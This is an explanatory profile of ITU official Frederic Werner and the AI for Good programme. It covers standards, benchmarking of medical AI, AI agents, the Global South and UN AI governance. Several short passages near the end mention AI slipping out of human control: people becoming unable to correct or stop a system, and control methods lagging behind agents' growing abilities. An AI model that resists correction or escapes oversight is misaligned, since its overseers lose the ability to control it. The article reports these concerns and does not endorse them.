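# Frederic Werner and the ITU's AI for Good Summit: standards, the Global South and UN-led AI governance

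## Who is Frederic Werner, and what is AI for Good?

Frederic Werner is an official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. He works in Geneva, where he heads the department that handles communications, membership and events for ITU's standards work. He is also chief of strategy and operations for AI for Good, ITU's programme on uses of artificial intelligence for development. AI for Good is best known for a yearly summit in Geneva, which began in 2017, but ITU also runs online events, competitions and training under the same name throughout the year. Werner speaks for the programme at conferences and in interviews, where he argues for international AI standards and for a UN-led process in which companies, academics and civil society (non-commercial groups such as charities and rights organisations) take part alongside governments.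 Promoting AI for Good is part of his job, so his accounts of its success are not independent assessments.

### ITU and the Sustainable Development Goals

ITU was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Its radiocommunication sector coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its development sector works on the digital divide, the gap between people and countries that have internet access, computing power and skills and those that don't. Werner works in the secretariat of the standardization sector, ITU-T.

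A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a technology should work, how engineers should test it or how it should connect with other equipment. ITU's members draft standards in study groups. *Overview of ITU Standardization Sector (ITU-T) Activities* (Werner, 2024) lists ten of these groups, on subjects from security to cable television. Universities, start-ups and companies in developing countries can join at reduced fees.

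ITU calls its finished standards Recommendations. More than 6,000 are in force, but according to ITU's website they become mandatory only when a country adopts them in its own law, although compliance is high. ITU's member states have also signed a treaty on international telecommunications, under which a reference to a Recommendation in the treaty does not give that Recommendation the treaty's legal status. ITU can therefore publish a standard for testing an AI system, but unlike governments, it cannot license the system, ban it or fine the company that built it. When Werner speaks of standards for AI, he means documents that companies can ignore unless a law or contract requires them.

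Officially, the "good" in AI for Good means the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which the UN's member states adopted in 2015. There are 17 goals, with 169 supporting targets for 2030, on issues such as hunger, health, education and climate. In his 2024 slides for ITU, Werner presents the SDGs as a way to choose what to work on. On the IoT For All podcast in 2023, he said that people could argue all day about what is good and that countries have different priorities, but every government has already agreed to the goals. He said the goals can therefore serve as "a kind of lighthouse", so that each meeting doesn't have to start over.

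This is a sensible way to get 194 governments into one room. But while the goals identify problems worth solving, they do not show whether a particular tool solves one, or what to do when a tool advances one target and sets back another. Werner granted part of this in the same interview, saying that AI could also harm many of the targets, for instance through job losses, and that the SDGs would not solve everything. He still thought the positive outweighed the negative, partly because his team sees more positive uses than negative ones. That is weak evidence, since a programme that advertises for beneficial uses of AI will mostly receive those.

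### Werner's career

Werner came to ITU from marketing and association work. He studied business and human resources, with a minor in communications, at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and later earned two MBAs, one in telecoms technology. His speaker biography at the World AI Cannes Festival lists two earlier jobs, without dates. As head of marketing and communications at the European Organization for Conformity Assessment, he ran training and events with the European Commission in EU candidate countries. He then became communications and programme director of ETIS, a telecoms association in Brussels, where he helped build a European network of chief information officers and cybersecurity professionals.

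Werner's title at ITU has changed from "head" to "chief". TechTarget's *Fred Werner*, an author page, lists him as head of the strategic engagement division in the standardization bureau, ITU-T's secretariat. The bureau reorganised in 2024, and ITU (2024) announced a new Strategic Engagement Department as the main change. Werner still called himself "Head" in *Strategic Engagement*, a set of slides from October of that year. ITU's *Chief, Strategic Engagement Department* then advertised the post of department chief at director grade, with a deadline of 19 March 2025. By February 2026 the host of a conference session in India was introducing him as the department's chief. This looks like a promotion, although some biographies, such as RegHorizon's *Frederic Werner*, use both words at once.

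The Cannes biography gives the fullest list of his team's work: digital marketing, membership and business development, analytics, fundraising, community building, event design and trials of AI tools for ITU's own office work. In his October 2024 slides, Werner described the department's purpose as attracting new topics, experts, audiences and members to the standards work. So he recruits the people who write standards and raises money for the places where they meet, while the study groups do the drafting.

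### Who founded the summit?

GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (2025) introduces Werner as "co-founder" of the summit. Other descriptions are a little more modest. The Cannes biography calls him "one of the creators", TechTarget describes him as "instrumental in the creation" of the summit, and the official biography on AI for Good's *About us* page calls him "co-creator".

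Neil Sahota, a former member of IBM's Watson team who advises the UN on AI, described how AI for Good began when he appeared with Werner on the IoT For All podcast. He said he was one of the people who came up with the idea in "a little conversation and reception" after a UN event, along with "Fred and everybody else". He didn't name the event or give the year.

Several people are credited with founding AI for Good or its summit. AI for Good's own page on its advisers says Sahota co-founded the initiative. It also says Amir Banifatemi, then at the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, co-founded the "movement" and helped establish the summit. IVECF's *Mr. Reinhard Scholl*, a conference biography, gives the title of co-founder to Scholl, who was deputy director of Werner's bureau and managing director of AI for Good from 2017 to 2023. A biography on ITU's website calls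 the Canadian investor Stephen Ibaraki the summit's founder, rather than a co-founder. The longest version of Ibaraki's claim is in IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*, which says he met ITU in May 2016 and later introduced it to XPRIZE. Its author, Dave O'Leary, was a partner in Ibaraki's investment firm, and he also wrote that the three-day summit was "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion" people, nearly the entire world population.

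Institutional records are more consistent. When ITU (2017) announced the first summit in March of that year, it named two organisers, itself and the XPRIZE Foundation. XPRIZE later wrote on ITU's news site that the two had come together to "co-create and launch" it. AI for Good traces the "spark" to ITU's collaboration with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition to use AI on global problems. ITU's undated *Steering Committee* page lists Banifatemi, Scholl and Ibaraki as the summit's committee members, but not Werner.

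These accounts can all be true. An idea at a reception, an introduction by an investor and an agreement between two institutions could easily be successive steps, and IBM's part in the prize fits with Sahota's presence. None of the accounts describes what Werner did in 2016 and 2017. He can fairly be described as one of several co-creators, on ITU's staff. Calling him a "co-founder" is defensible only if the reader knows how many others hold the title.

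### From slides to Geneva Digital Week

The first summit ran from 7 to 9 June 2017 and drew over 400 people, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li. In a February 2026 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI for Good Technology That Empowers People* (2026), Werner recalled that the early discussions were about fear, promise and hype, and that most solutions "existed in fancy PowerPoint slides". ITU held the second summit in 2018, again with XPRIZE, and with 32 UN agencies as partners. That number has since passed 50.

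Because of the pandemic, ITU moved AI for Good online in March 2020. It held hundreds of sessions under the motto "All Year, Always Online" and kept the online programme when travel resumed. Then generative AI, which produces text and images on request, reached the general public. Five weeks before the July 2023 summit, Werner said it was in a way the first one, because the earlier meetings had prepared for a future that had now arrived. He defended those years of preparation by arguing that if people had had five years of productive discussion before the dot-com boom, they might have designed the internet with more care for privacy and security. This comparison is hard to test, and he did not name a design decision in AI that the early summits had changed. The 2023 summit in Geneva also featured about 55 robots and a press conference at which humanoid robots took questions. By 2025, Werner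 said, the unofficial theme was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

ITU's member states gave the programme a formal mandate at their 2022 conference in Bucharest. ITU cites 2024 resolutions of the UN General Assembly and of its own standards assembly as further support.

Attendance has grown enormously from 400, though it is hard to say exactly how much. Soumoshree Mukherjee reported in *The American Bazaar* that the 2025 summit had over 11,000 attendees from 169 countries, with 20,000 more online. For July 2026, ITU reported over 12,000 participants from 177 countries across both AI for Good and the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development named after the World Summit on the Information Society. ITU ran the two in the same "Geneva Digital Week", which had opened with the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its closing statement gives no separate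 count for AI for Good. Mukherjee does not make clear whether the 2025 number includes WSIS participants, so the rise from 11,000 to 12,000 may not mean that the AI summit itself grew.

### The rest of the year

Werner often complains that people think of AI for Good as an annual event. In 2023 he said the online programme held about 150 events a year, and AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit* gives a similar figure of over 160. Since 2022 a free community site, the Neural Network, has hosted recordings of past sessions and helped participants find one another. In his 2026 talk Werner grouped all this activity under three pillars: solutions, skills and standards.

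The solutions work includes the Innovation Factory, a year-long pitching contest open to any start-up whose AI could advance the SDGs. Werner stresses that entrants bring products that already exist. For the machine-learning challenges, ITU instead publishes a problem and data, and anyone may try to build a solution.

The skills pillar is newer. In 2023, Werner listed standards work, start-ups and challenges as the "action arm" of AI for Good, with no separate category for training. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he announced the AI Skills Coalition, which offers open AI courses with a focus on developing countries. Zheng (2025), in *The Davos AI agenda*, counts over 25 partner organisations but quotes Werner as saying 30, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Deloitte.

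In July 2026 ITU added the AI for Good Lab, for developing and emerging economies. ITU's *AI ambition to action* says the Lab will help governments assess their readiness for AI and write policy, train people, and provide public infrastructure, meaning open datasets, computing power and a "sandbox" where a country can test a system before relying on it. The Lab builds on earlier sandbox projects with ten countries, including Cameroon, Nepal and Peru. One stated aim is to get countries past isolated pilot projects, a common failure in development work, but the Lab is too new to have shown whether it can.

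Werner said in February 2026 that ITU had over 400 AI standards "published or in development". That total includes unfinished standards, which can outnumber the published ones. According to his 2024 slides, the ITU working group on AI in multimedia had 13 approved standards and 54 still in development.

Most of the other numbers measure participation, applications or pledges of money. AI for Good has 37,000 contributors in over 180 countries. ITU announced the Lab in *The ITU's AI for Good Lab launches to help developing economies* (PR Newswire, 2026), and the Japanese edition of that release adds that the Innovation Factory has involved more than 1,000 start-ups from over 80 countries. AI Commons reports 219 submissions to a call for use cases and over 2 million dollars in financial commitments to another AI for Good scheme. An approved standard is at least a finished product, but a result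 in the sense the SDGs require would be a change in somebody's life or surroundings, such as a better harvest or a lower electricity bill. Finding such a result requires following a single project to its end.

Werner's favourite example in 2023 was rainfall. Germany has more weather stations than all of Africa, he said, and closing the gap with conventional stations would be a huge undertaking. With TinyML, which is machine learning on very small, cheap processors, scattered devices could instead listen to rain and send their readings to the cloud, where AI would estimate the weather. The idea is attractive, and ITU ran a challenge on it. Werner did not say how accurate the devices were, or whether any African weather service had used one.

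He documented a contest on 5G energy use in more detail. Mobile networks use a lot of electricity, and an operator that wants to cut its bill first needs a model that predicts how much each base station will use under given conditions. According to Werner's 2024 slides for ITU, the organisers collected data from 200 base stations over more than two months in the first quarter of 2023. In the second quarter they settled the problem statement and removed sensitive details from the data. Contestants submitted their models online in the third quarter and could follow their rank on a live leaderboard. The organisers assessed the entries in the fourth quarter, and the contest led to a webinar, a technical report and published code. The slides don't include a winner or a figure for energy saved. To measure the savings, an operator would have to use a model in a live network and compare its electricity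 bills from before and after.

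## How does he think principles for AI can be put into practice?

Werner thinks AI already has plenty of principles. In *To make AI truly inclusive, don’t leave it to the experts*, an undated interview with the magazine of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, he counted more than 700 guidelines on AI policy and governance. "We know what the problems are," he said, and listed bias, safety, transparency and accountability among them. But a mayor or a hospital manager still has no easy way to check whether a particular product meets the guidelines, and Werner wants technical standards to provide one.

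ITU's phrase for this is "From principles to practice", the title of a 2025 roundtable for 100 leaders from governments, standards bodies and companies. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the people who write governance frameworks and the people who write technical standards too often work with little contact. Werner talks about the "building blocks" of useful AI and the "bottlenecks" that keep it from spreading.

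### From a problem to a standard

Werner compares ITU to a funnel. Companies, universities, charities and governments bring in problems, and a focus group, a temporary working group that outsiders can join, sorts through them. To join the newest one, participants need only come from a member country and open a free ITU account. In his 2024 slides, Werner distinguishes these open groups, which "define new directions", from the study groups, where ITU's members write the standards.

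A focus group starts with a gap analysis, in which participants list existing standards, look for overlaps and note what is missing. Then they collect promising uses of AI and propose benchmarks, best practices and ways to share data. Werner told the IoT For All podcast that the groups on health, farming and natural disasters do much the same work, although their subjects have little in common. They also consider questions that he thinks start-ups postpone, such as whether a tool would work in 54 African countries or for someone with a disability.

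The work often stalls because people are reluctant to share data. Werner said that when someone in a meeting asks who has data, all the hands go up, but when someone asks who is willing to share it, "everyone looks at their shoes". One remedy he mentioned is homomorphic encryption, which lets a company calculate on scrambled data without seeing the original numbers. Only the data's owner can unscramble the answer. Werner said that some privacy techniques of this kind are well known but need to be used on a much larger scale.

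A focus group's reports go to a parent study group, whose members decide what to take further. The reports themselves are not even voluntary standards. Werner says the material "eventually" enters the standards process, and ITU's *AI/ML (Pre-)Standardization* describes it as a basis for the study groups' work.

The finished standards mostly cover telecoms and media engineering. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General wrote for ITU's governing Council, mentions an image format that relies on machine learning, methods for predicting speech quality and work on balancing the load in mobile networks. It also mentions a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, which comes closer to what Werner has in mind. Work such as load balancing is useful but doesn't put an ethical principle into practice, so the size of ITU's AI catalogue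 is a poor guide to how well his argument works.

### Testing a skin-cancer app

Werner's argument is most concrete on health. One of his examples is using a mobile phone to detect skin cancer. He told Huawei that even in developed countries people may wait a year to see a dermatologist, so a good app could help a lot. But a hospital manager may have hundreds or thousands of health applications to choose from, and until recently had no common way to compare them.

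ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Focus Group on AI for Health in July 2018. It had more than 20 topic groups, each on a single medical problem, such as skin disease, tuberculosis or snakebite. Each group had to define the task, find cases with known diagnoses and agree on how to score an algorithm's answers.

The central idea was to benchmark on undisclosed test data. If developers have the test images, they can adjust an app until it does well on them, and its score then doesn't reliably show how it will do with new patients. So the organisers keep the images and diagnoses secret and run each developer's algorithm on the images.

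Even a secret test can mislead a buyer if the organisers publish only an average. In an invented example, the test includes 1,000 people with skin cancer, 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin. The app detects the cancer in 837 of the light-skinned patients, so its sensitivity, the share of real cancers it catches, is 93% for them. It detects the cancer in 63 of the dark-skinned patients, a sensitivity of 63%. Overall it catches 900 of the 1,000 cancers, or 90%.

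A hospital that knows only the 90% might buy the app for a city where most patients have dark skin, and the app would miss more than a third of the cancers there. To prevent this, the organisers have to report results for each group separately and include enough cases from each. With only ten cancers in the smaller group, a single extra miss would lower that group's measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. They also have to count false alarms, because an app that labels every mole as cancer has a sensitivity of 100%.

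Werner makes the same point without numbers. He says the biggest challenge is ensuring that a tool works equally well for men, women, children, the elderly and people with different skin colours, including in places with unreliable electricity. I find this the most convincing part of his case because a laboratory can measure this kind of fairness.

A standard can require developers to publish that an app catches 63% of cancers, but a health ministry or a hospital has to decide whether that is good enough. In a district without a dermatologist, the app might be better than nothing, or it might be worse if a false all-clear stops people from travelling to a clinic.

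Werner told Huawei that the health experts had "created a system" for testing algorithms. The focus group also produced reports, and its members contributed to the guidance on regulating health AI that WHO published in October 2023. By then ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization had launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health. ITU (2025) reported that the initiative had restructured and adopted a roadmap. In March 2026, more than seven years after the focus group began, ITU still listed the initiative under "pre-standardization". The group may well have improved how researchers test medical AI, but its history is not an example of moving quickly from a problem to a standard that hospitals use.

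### Too early or too late

Werner says standardization has a "sweet spot": "standardize too early and you stifle innovation", but wait too long and there may be harm. An early standard can commit an industry to a design before anyone knows which is best, while a late one arrives after companies have built incompatible products that customers depend on. Werner thinks regulation has much the same problem. ITU's impact report *AI for Good* adds that rushed standards lose credibility, particularly on a subject like bias, where nobody can check compliance without detailed definitions.

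This is sensible, but it gives no way to recognise the sweet spot before it has passed. Focus groups partly solve this problem, because experts can agree on vocabulary and test methods early without committing anyone to a design. But the groups still have to start in time, and ITU was not early with AI agents.

In July 2025 ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, told the summit that AI agents could already operate desktops, book holidays and complete purchases, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). On 9 July 2026, ITU (2026) announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, with meetings planned for Paris in November 2026 and Geneva in January 2027. Debora Comparin, one of its co-chairs, said agents would "soon" negotiate and transact for people and that common foundations were needed before then, but by Bogdan-Martin's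 account agents could already make purchases sixteen months before the group's planned first meeting.

The group has chosen its problem well. Suppose an agent tries to buy a plane ticket. The airline needs to know whose agent it is, how much its owner has allowed it to spend and whether the owner has since changed their mind. The group's terms of reference, published by ITU, include a study of "delegation artefacts", digital proofs that a person has authorised an agent to act. Another planned study treats trust as something an agent can lose. A service would keep checking the agent's behaviour and withdraw permission if that behaviour changed. The group may also examine whether X.509 can be extended to agents. X.509 is ITU's standard for digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine.

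The co-chairs want to do more than the group's remit allows. Its terms of reference exclude AI governance, the protocols that agents use and the content of national digital IDs. The group can work out how an agent might prove that it has permission to make a payment, but it is not supposed to say which payments governments should let agents make. In *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, Constantin (2026) observed that ITU was starting with "a focus group rather than a rulebook". She also noted that many organisations cannot say how many agents they are running or what each one may do. An identity standard could help with that problem.

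### Bringing in regulators and counting the standards

On 29 May 2024, ITU held AI Governance Day in Geneva to bring the people who write rules into the same conversation. ITU's *Maximizing benefits, minimizing risks and bridging the AI tooling gap* (2024) describes a five-hour in-person session in which each table discussed one of three themes: how AI governance would evolve, how to implement it, and how to ensure inclusion and trust.

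The participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Rumman Chowdhury of the AI-testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, Lane Dilg of OpenAI, and telecoms regulators from Colombia, Uruguay, Mauritius, Mexico and Thailand. ITU asked for case studies of "successful – and less successful" attempts to put AI rules into effect, which was a good request because officials seldom discuss their failures at international meetings. The participants could not adopt rules in a morning of table discussions, so the main benefit was probably experience that regulators could use at home. The following year's AI Governance Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, which was also non-binding.

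The AI Standards Exchange Database is a more tangible product. ITU presented it at the summit on 11 July 2025, on a panel with the leaders of three other standards bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. By March 2026 it listed over 800 standards and technical publications from the four organisations. It makes the first step of a gap analysis much easier, because a committee can look up what exists before it drafts something new. A hospital can search it too, but the database does not show which companies follow the standards.

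ITU has given confusing counts of its AI standards. In July 2025 Bogdan-Martin said ITU had published over 150 and had more than 100 under development, a little over 250 in total. Four months later ITU told a UN commission that it had "over 470 AI standards" published or in development. In February 2026 Werner put the number at over 400. The report to the Council in March again gave a figure of over 470, but for "AI standards and related publications".

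That last wording probably explains most of the difference. Otherwise ITU would have had to add about 200 standards in four months, which is unlikely for an organisation that works by consensus. The safest figure for finished standards is Bogdan-Martin's count of about 150 in mid-2025, because the 470 documents include some that are not standards.

### Is ITU the right place for this?

Even a finished standard is usually voluntary. Bogdan-Martin says standards should not be seen as constraints on innovation. In her view, they turn values that countries have agreed on into systems that work together and that people trust. Seizo Onoe, who directs the bureau where Werner works, says the consensus behind a standard gives new industries clarity.

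X.509 is good evidence for them. Browser makers and websites use it all over the world, largely because a certificate is useless unless both sides read it the same way. A fairness test, by contrast, costs the developer money and may reveal an embarrassing defect, and the app will run just as well without it. So I expect companies to adopt ITU's standards for connecting agents much faster than its standards for testing whether a medical app works on dark skin, unless hospitals or governments insist on the test.

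It is also hard to know who has adopted which standards. A company can follow an ITU standard without telling anyone, or advertise that it follows one without proof. The number of hospitals that require a particular test in their purchasing contracts would be a better measure of whether Werner's idea is working than the number of documents in a database.

ITU also faces competition from other standards bodies. ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, whose standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already lets auditors certify companies. In the EU, European standards bodies are writing standards meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. ITU has responded by working with ISO and IEC on standards for detecting deepfakes, and the three organised an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. Under its terms of reference, the agents group is also supposed to consider early on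 which organisation should develop each result. Even so, the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) praises the AI for Good summits but insists that ITU stay within its mandate and avoid repeating other organisations' work.

A more serious objection is that companies that draft standards can shape them around their own products. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. It also reported that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. A government that does so may adopt a surveillance system's assumptions along with its technical details.

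ITU generally defends its process as open and based on consensus. Other members can object, but only if they send someone. Equipment makers have an obvious reason to pay for engineers to attend years of meetings, while a privacy group has to find the money elsewhere. Open focus groups help at the start, but the members-only study groups decide what becomes a standard. Companies outside China also have an interest in the process. Executives from both Huawei and Amazon Web Services spoke at ITU's "principles to practice" roundtable.

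Some governments want ITU to do less on AI. ITU's mandate from Bucharest is Resolution 214, and it now also cites a 2025 resolution on development from Baku. Before the members met again in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed rewriting Resolution 214. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Such a ban might have left the engineering standards alone, but it would have prevented much of what Werner wants to use them for.

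The conference ended on 27 November with a broad agreement on AI. Gibson (2026) reported in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that members want ITU to promote secure and interoperable AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. Her list of priorities does not mention AI ethics or regulation, but her summary is too short to show whether the American proposal succeeded. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states attending signed the conference's Final Acts, and that ITU let only authorised users see the provisional text.

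## What does he say about AI's risks, and about who should govern AI?

Werner expects a great deal of AI, and his worries about it are fairly conventional. At the World AI Cannes Festival in early 2023 he called it probably "the most transformational event" in history, one that would change how people work and what they value. *Frederic Werner talks AI for Good*, Pizzuto's write-up of the interview for AI for Good itself, cites a mapping in which AI could help with 134 of the SDG targets and harm 59. There are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be on both lists. For example, a machine that raises crop yields but puts farm labourers out of work would count once on each side. A simple tally also gives a small benefit the same weight as a large harm.

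### What worries him

A few months later, on the IoT For All podcast, Werner put job loss first. He said it "seemed like a far away thing that might happen" when the summit began in 2017, but ChatGPT had let almost everyone imagine what AI could do to their own work. He also mentioned biased data, machines that make decisions, safety, security, privacy and a wider digital divide. Extending his dot-com comparison, he said earlier debate might also have helped with business models and online bullying. But he worried that people had temporarily lost sight of AI's benefits, such as DeepMind's work on protein folding, which could help researchers find new drugs.

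Neil Sahota, the other guest, said that nobody can pause AI because every country, company and individual would have to agree. Werner agreed with him that culture matters more than technology, but did not say whether a pause was possible or desirable, though people sometimes take Sahota's view to be ITU's position.

Werner made his most dramatic statement on risk in New Delhi in February 2026, in a talk transcribed by Digital Watch. He described meeting Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people could control an AI much smarter than they are. Yampolskiy had asked whether "for good" meant beneficial or forever, and then what would happen if AI were the last thing humans invented. Werner told his audience they might disagree, but it was easy to imagine AI making most future inventions or helping with them. In that case, he said, AI had better be good in both senses.

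The idea is much older. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Werner left out that condition, the part AI safety researchers worry about most. He went on to talk about AI agents and robots, and soon about affordable health care and disaster response.

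Werner has mixed views about AI's effect on jobs. According to The American Bazaar, he encourages people to use AI to create new possibilities instead of doing the same things faster, but his "practical brain" sees a tighter market for new graduates and a threat to women's jobs in some industries, especially in developing countries. The cause of the graduates' trouble is uncertain. Cartwright, in *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, notes that some analysts blame overhiring after the pandemic. Werner's main remedy is to teach AI skills to people of all ages, which is also the purpose of ITU's AI Skills Coalition. Training could help graduates compete for jobs, but it won't bring back junior posts that companies no longer advertise.

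By July 2026 he was emphasizing AI's benefits. "Where you look is where you go," he said in GZERO Media's *Empowering local communities using AI* (2026), urging governments, technologists and businesses to invest in AI for global problems instead of focusing only on the risks. This is good advice about funding, because private investors have little reason to pay for a flood warning system in a poor district. But it is weaker on risk, since the companies building the most capable systems will carry on whatever the summit's audience focuses on. He discussed AI's opportunities and risks again at the UN General Assembly that September, in an interview for GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026).

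Apart from the Yampolskiy anecdote, Werner has said little about loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. When he spoke to Huawei about safety, he gave the example of an unsafe self-driving car. He mostly leaves the subject to the people ITU invites. In 2023 he named Stuart Russell among the "leading minds" coming to Geneva to discuss how to manage generative AI.

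The UN now also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. These findings are much more alarming than anything on Werner's list. An official who promotes useful applications can reasonably leave such risks to scientists, but someone who heard only Werner would learn mostly about problems with familiar remedies, such as better data, training and standards.

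### Why not leave AI to the experts?

Werner told GZERO Media in 2025 that "AI is too important to be left to the experts." He has said this for years, and ITU's *Harnessing AI for humanity* uses nearly the same words. He likes to add that the experts would say so too.

One argument for giving people who have to live with AI a say in it is that they know things experts may not. For example, a nurse in a rural clinic knows how often the power fails, which an engineer in California probably doesn't. The other argument is that including them is fair, even when experts know more. Cartwright applies this to standards, writing that global norms may not reflect the needs of emerging economies if those economies have no part in setting them.

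The argument from knowledge doesn't require the UN, because a company can consult nurses on its own. Fairness between countries is harder to arrange. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* quotes the World Economic Forum's count of 118 countries that are not party to any significant international AI governance initiative. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the governments that wanted a UN process value it for its legitimacy, because only the UN lets every country take part.

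Werner argues for multistakeholder governance of AI, in which governments are not the only participants. He says AI is a geopolitical, economic and cultural matter as well as a technical one, and he presents ITU's mix of states, companies and universities as a model. Civil society groups dispute how much say they get in multistakeholder governance in practice.

He also thinks countries are closer to agreement than they seem. In the Huawei interview, he said Europe leans towards consumer protection and the United States towards the free market, but nobody wants unethical AI, decisions based on flawed data or dangerous autonomous cars. This is true, but governments can agree on all of it and still disagree about who decides whether a car is safe and who pays when it crashes.

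### Kenya's phones and Sri Lanka's farms

Werner starts his case for the Global South with the people who have no internet. He put their number at 2.6 billion in July 2025, and a year later a new ITU commission of heads of state and company chiefs used a figure of 2.2 billion. Computing power is even less evenly spread. Bogdan-Martin said in GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin* that only 32 countries had meaningful capacity and that 85% of countries had no AI strategy.

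His favourite precedent is mobile money in Kenya. Since 2007 Kenyans have been able to send money through simple menus on a basic phone, while local shopkeepers take in and pay out the cash. This let millions of people save and pay without waiting for a bank to open a branch nearby. Werner told Cartwright that AI could follow a similar path, though not automatically. People would also need skills, standards and safeguards.

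The Kenyan precedent is encouraging because the service ran on phones that many people already owned. It let Kenya skip building bank branches, but it still needed phone masts. An AI service that runs in a distant data centre needs a better connection than a text message does, every time somebody asks a question. That is why Werner is so interested in edge AI, which runs on the user's device or close to it.

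Alagan Mahalingam, the founder of the software company Rootcode, spoke in the New Delhi session that Werner opened. According to Digital Watch's report, he described a phone app his company built for farmers in Portugal, which analysed soil nutrition and detected plant diseases. The app worked there, but when the company took it to mountain villages in Sri Lanka, the connection was too unreliable to run it.

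Mahalingam worked backwards from the farmer's task. A general-purpose model is large partly because it has to cover law, poetry and football as well as plants. A farmer with a sick crop needs help only with plants, so the company could make a smaller, specialised model that ran locally and answered without a signal. The story shows that a local model can solve the connection problem, but the report of the session includes no error rates or harvest data to show how good the advice was.

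Besides helping where coverage is poor, edge AI can respond faster and protect privacy. Brijesh Lall of IIT Delhi works on remote touch, where a response may have to arrive within 10 milliseconds, too fast for a round trip to a distant server. Ranjitha Prasad of IIIT Delhi described federated learning, which can keep private data on the device. Each phone trains its own copy of a model on the data it holds and sends only the resulting changes to a server. The server combines the changes from many phones and sends back an improved model, so the phones still need a connection from time to time. This lets a hospital or a farmer contribute to the model without handing over the original records.

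Edge AI also makes some risks harder to manage. Developers need a copy of a model to shrink it, which makes open models attractive to poorer countries, but Cartwright notes that people can also misuse open models. If a company finds that its cloud service gives dangerous advice about pesticides, it can correct the service for everyone the same day, but a model on a phone in a village without coverage will keep giving the old advice until somebody updates it.

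Language is a further obstacle, because a small model that fits on a farmer's phone is of little use if she can't read its answers. Werner says inclusive AI will take investment in local languages, digital skills and community-led projects. At the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance, a co-chair said that only a fraction of the world's 7,000 languages had the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI.

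### The first Global Dialogue

That meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Its mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions that help AI contribute to the SDGs and close digital divides. It does not include writing binding rules.

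The co-chairs were UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but 193 is the number entitled to attend.

The UN Dialogue and AI for Good are separate, but they are easy to confuse. ITU ran the Dialogue's secretariat jointly with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and Bogdan-Martin spoke at the opening. The AI for Good summit began in Geneva on the Dialogue's second day. The 2025 summit had also included its own "AI Governance Dialogue", which ITU organised (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). The UN Dialogue is a political process that answers to the General Assembly, and most of its programme consisted of government statements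 and policy panels. The summit is ITU's own event, with workshops, demonstrations and start-ups. In New Delhi, Werner introduced López and Tammsaar as guests.

Their conclusions were nevertheless close to his. In the closing session, transcribed in United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Tammsaar said that the world did not lack ambition or principles but "practical mechanisms". In September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

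- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills need sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few, if any, delegations would object to these. The disagreements are more informative. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

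The consultations before the meeting are especially awkward for Werner because he argues for the Global South's priorities and for giving companies, academics and civil society a voice as if the two went together, and in this case they didn't. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. If those groups had had as much influence as the governments, the Dialogue might have spent more time on the risks that Werner says least about.

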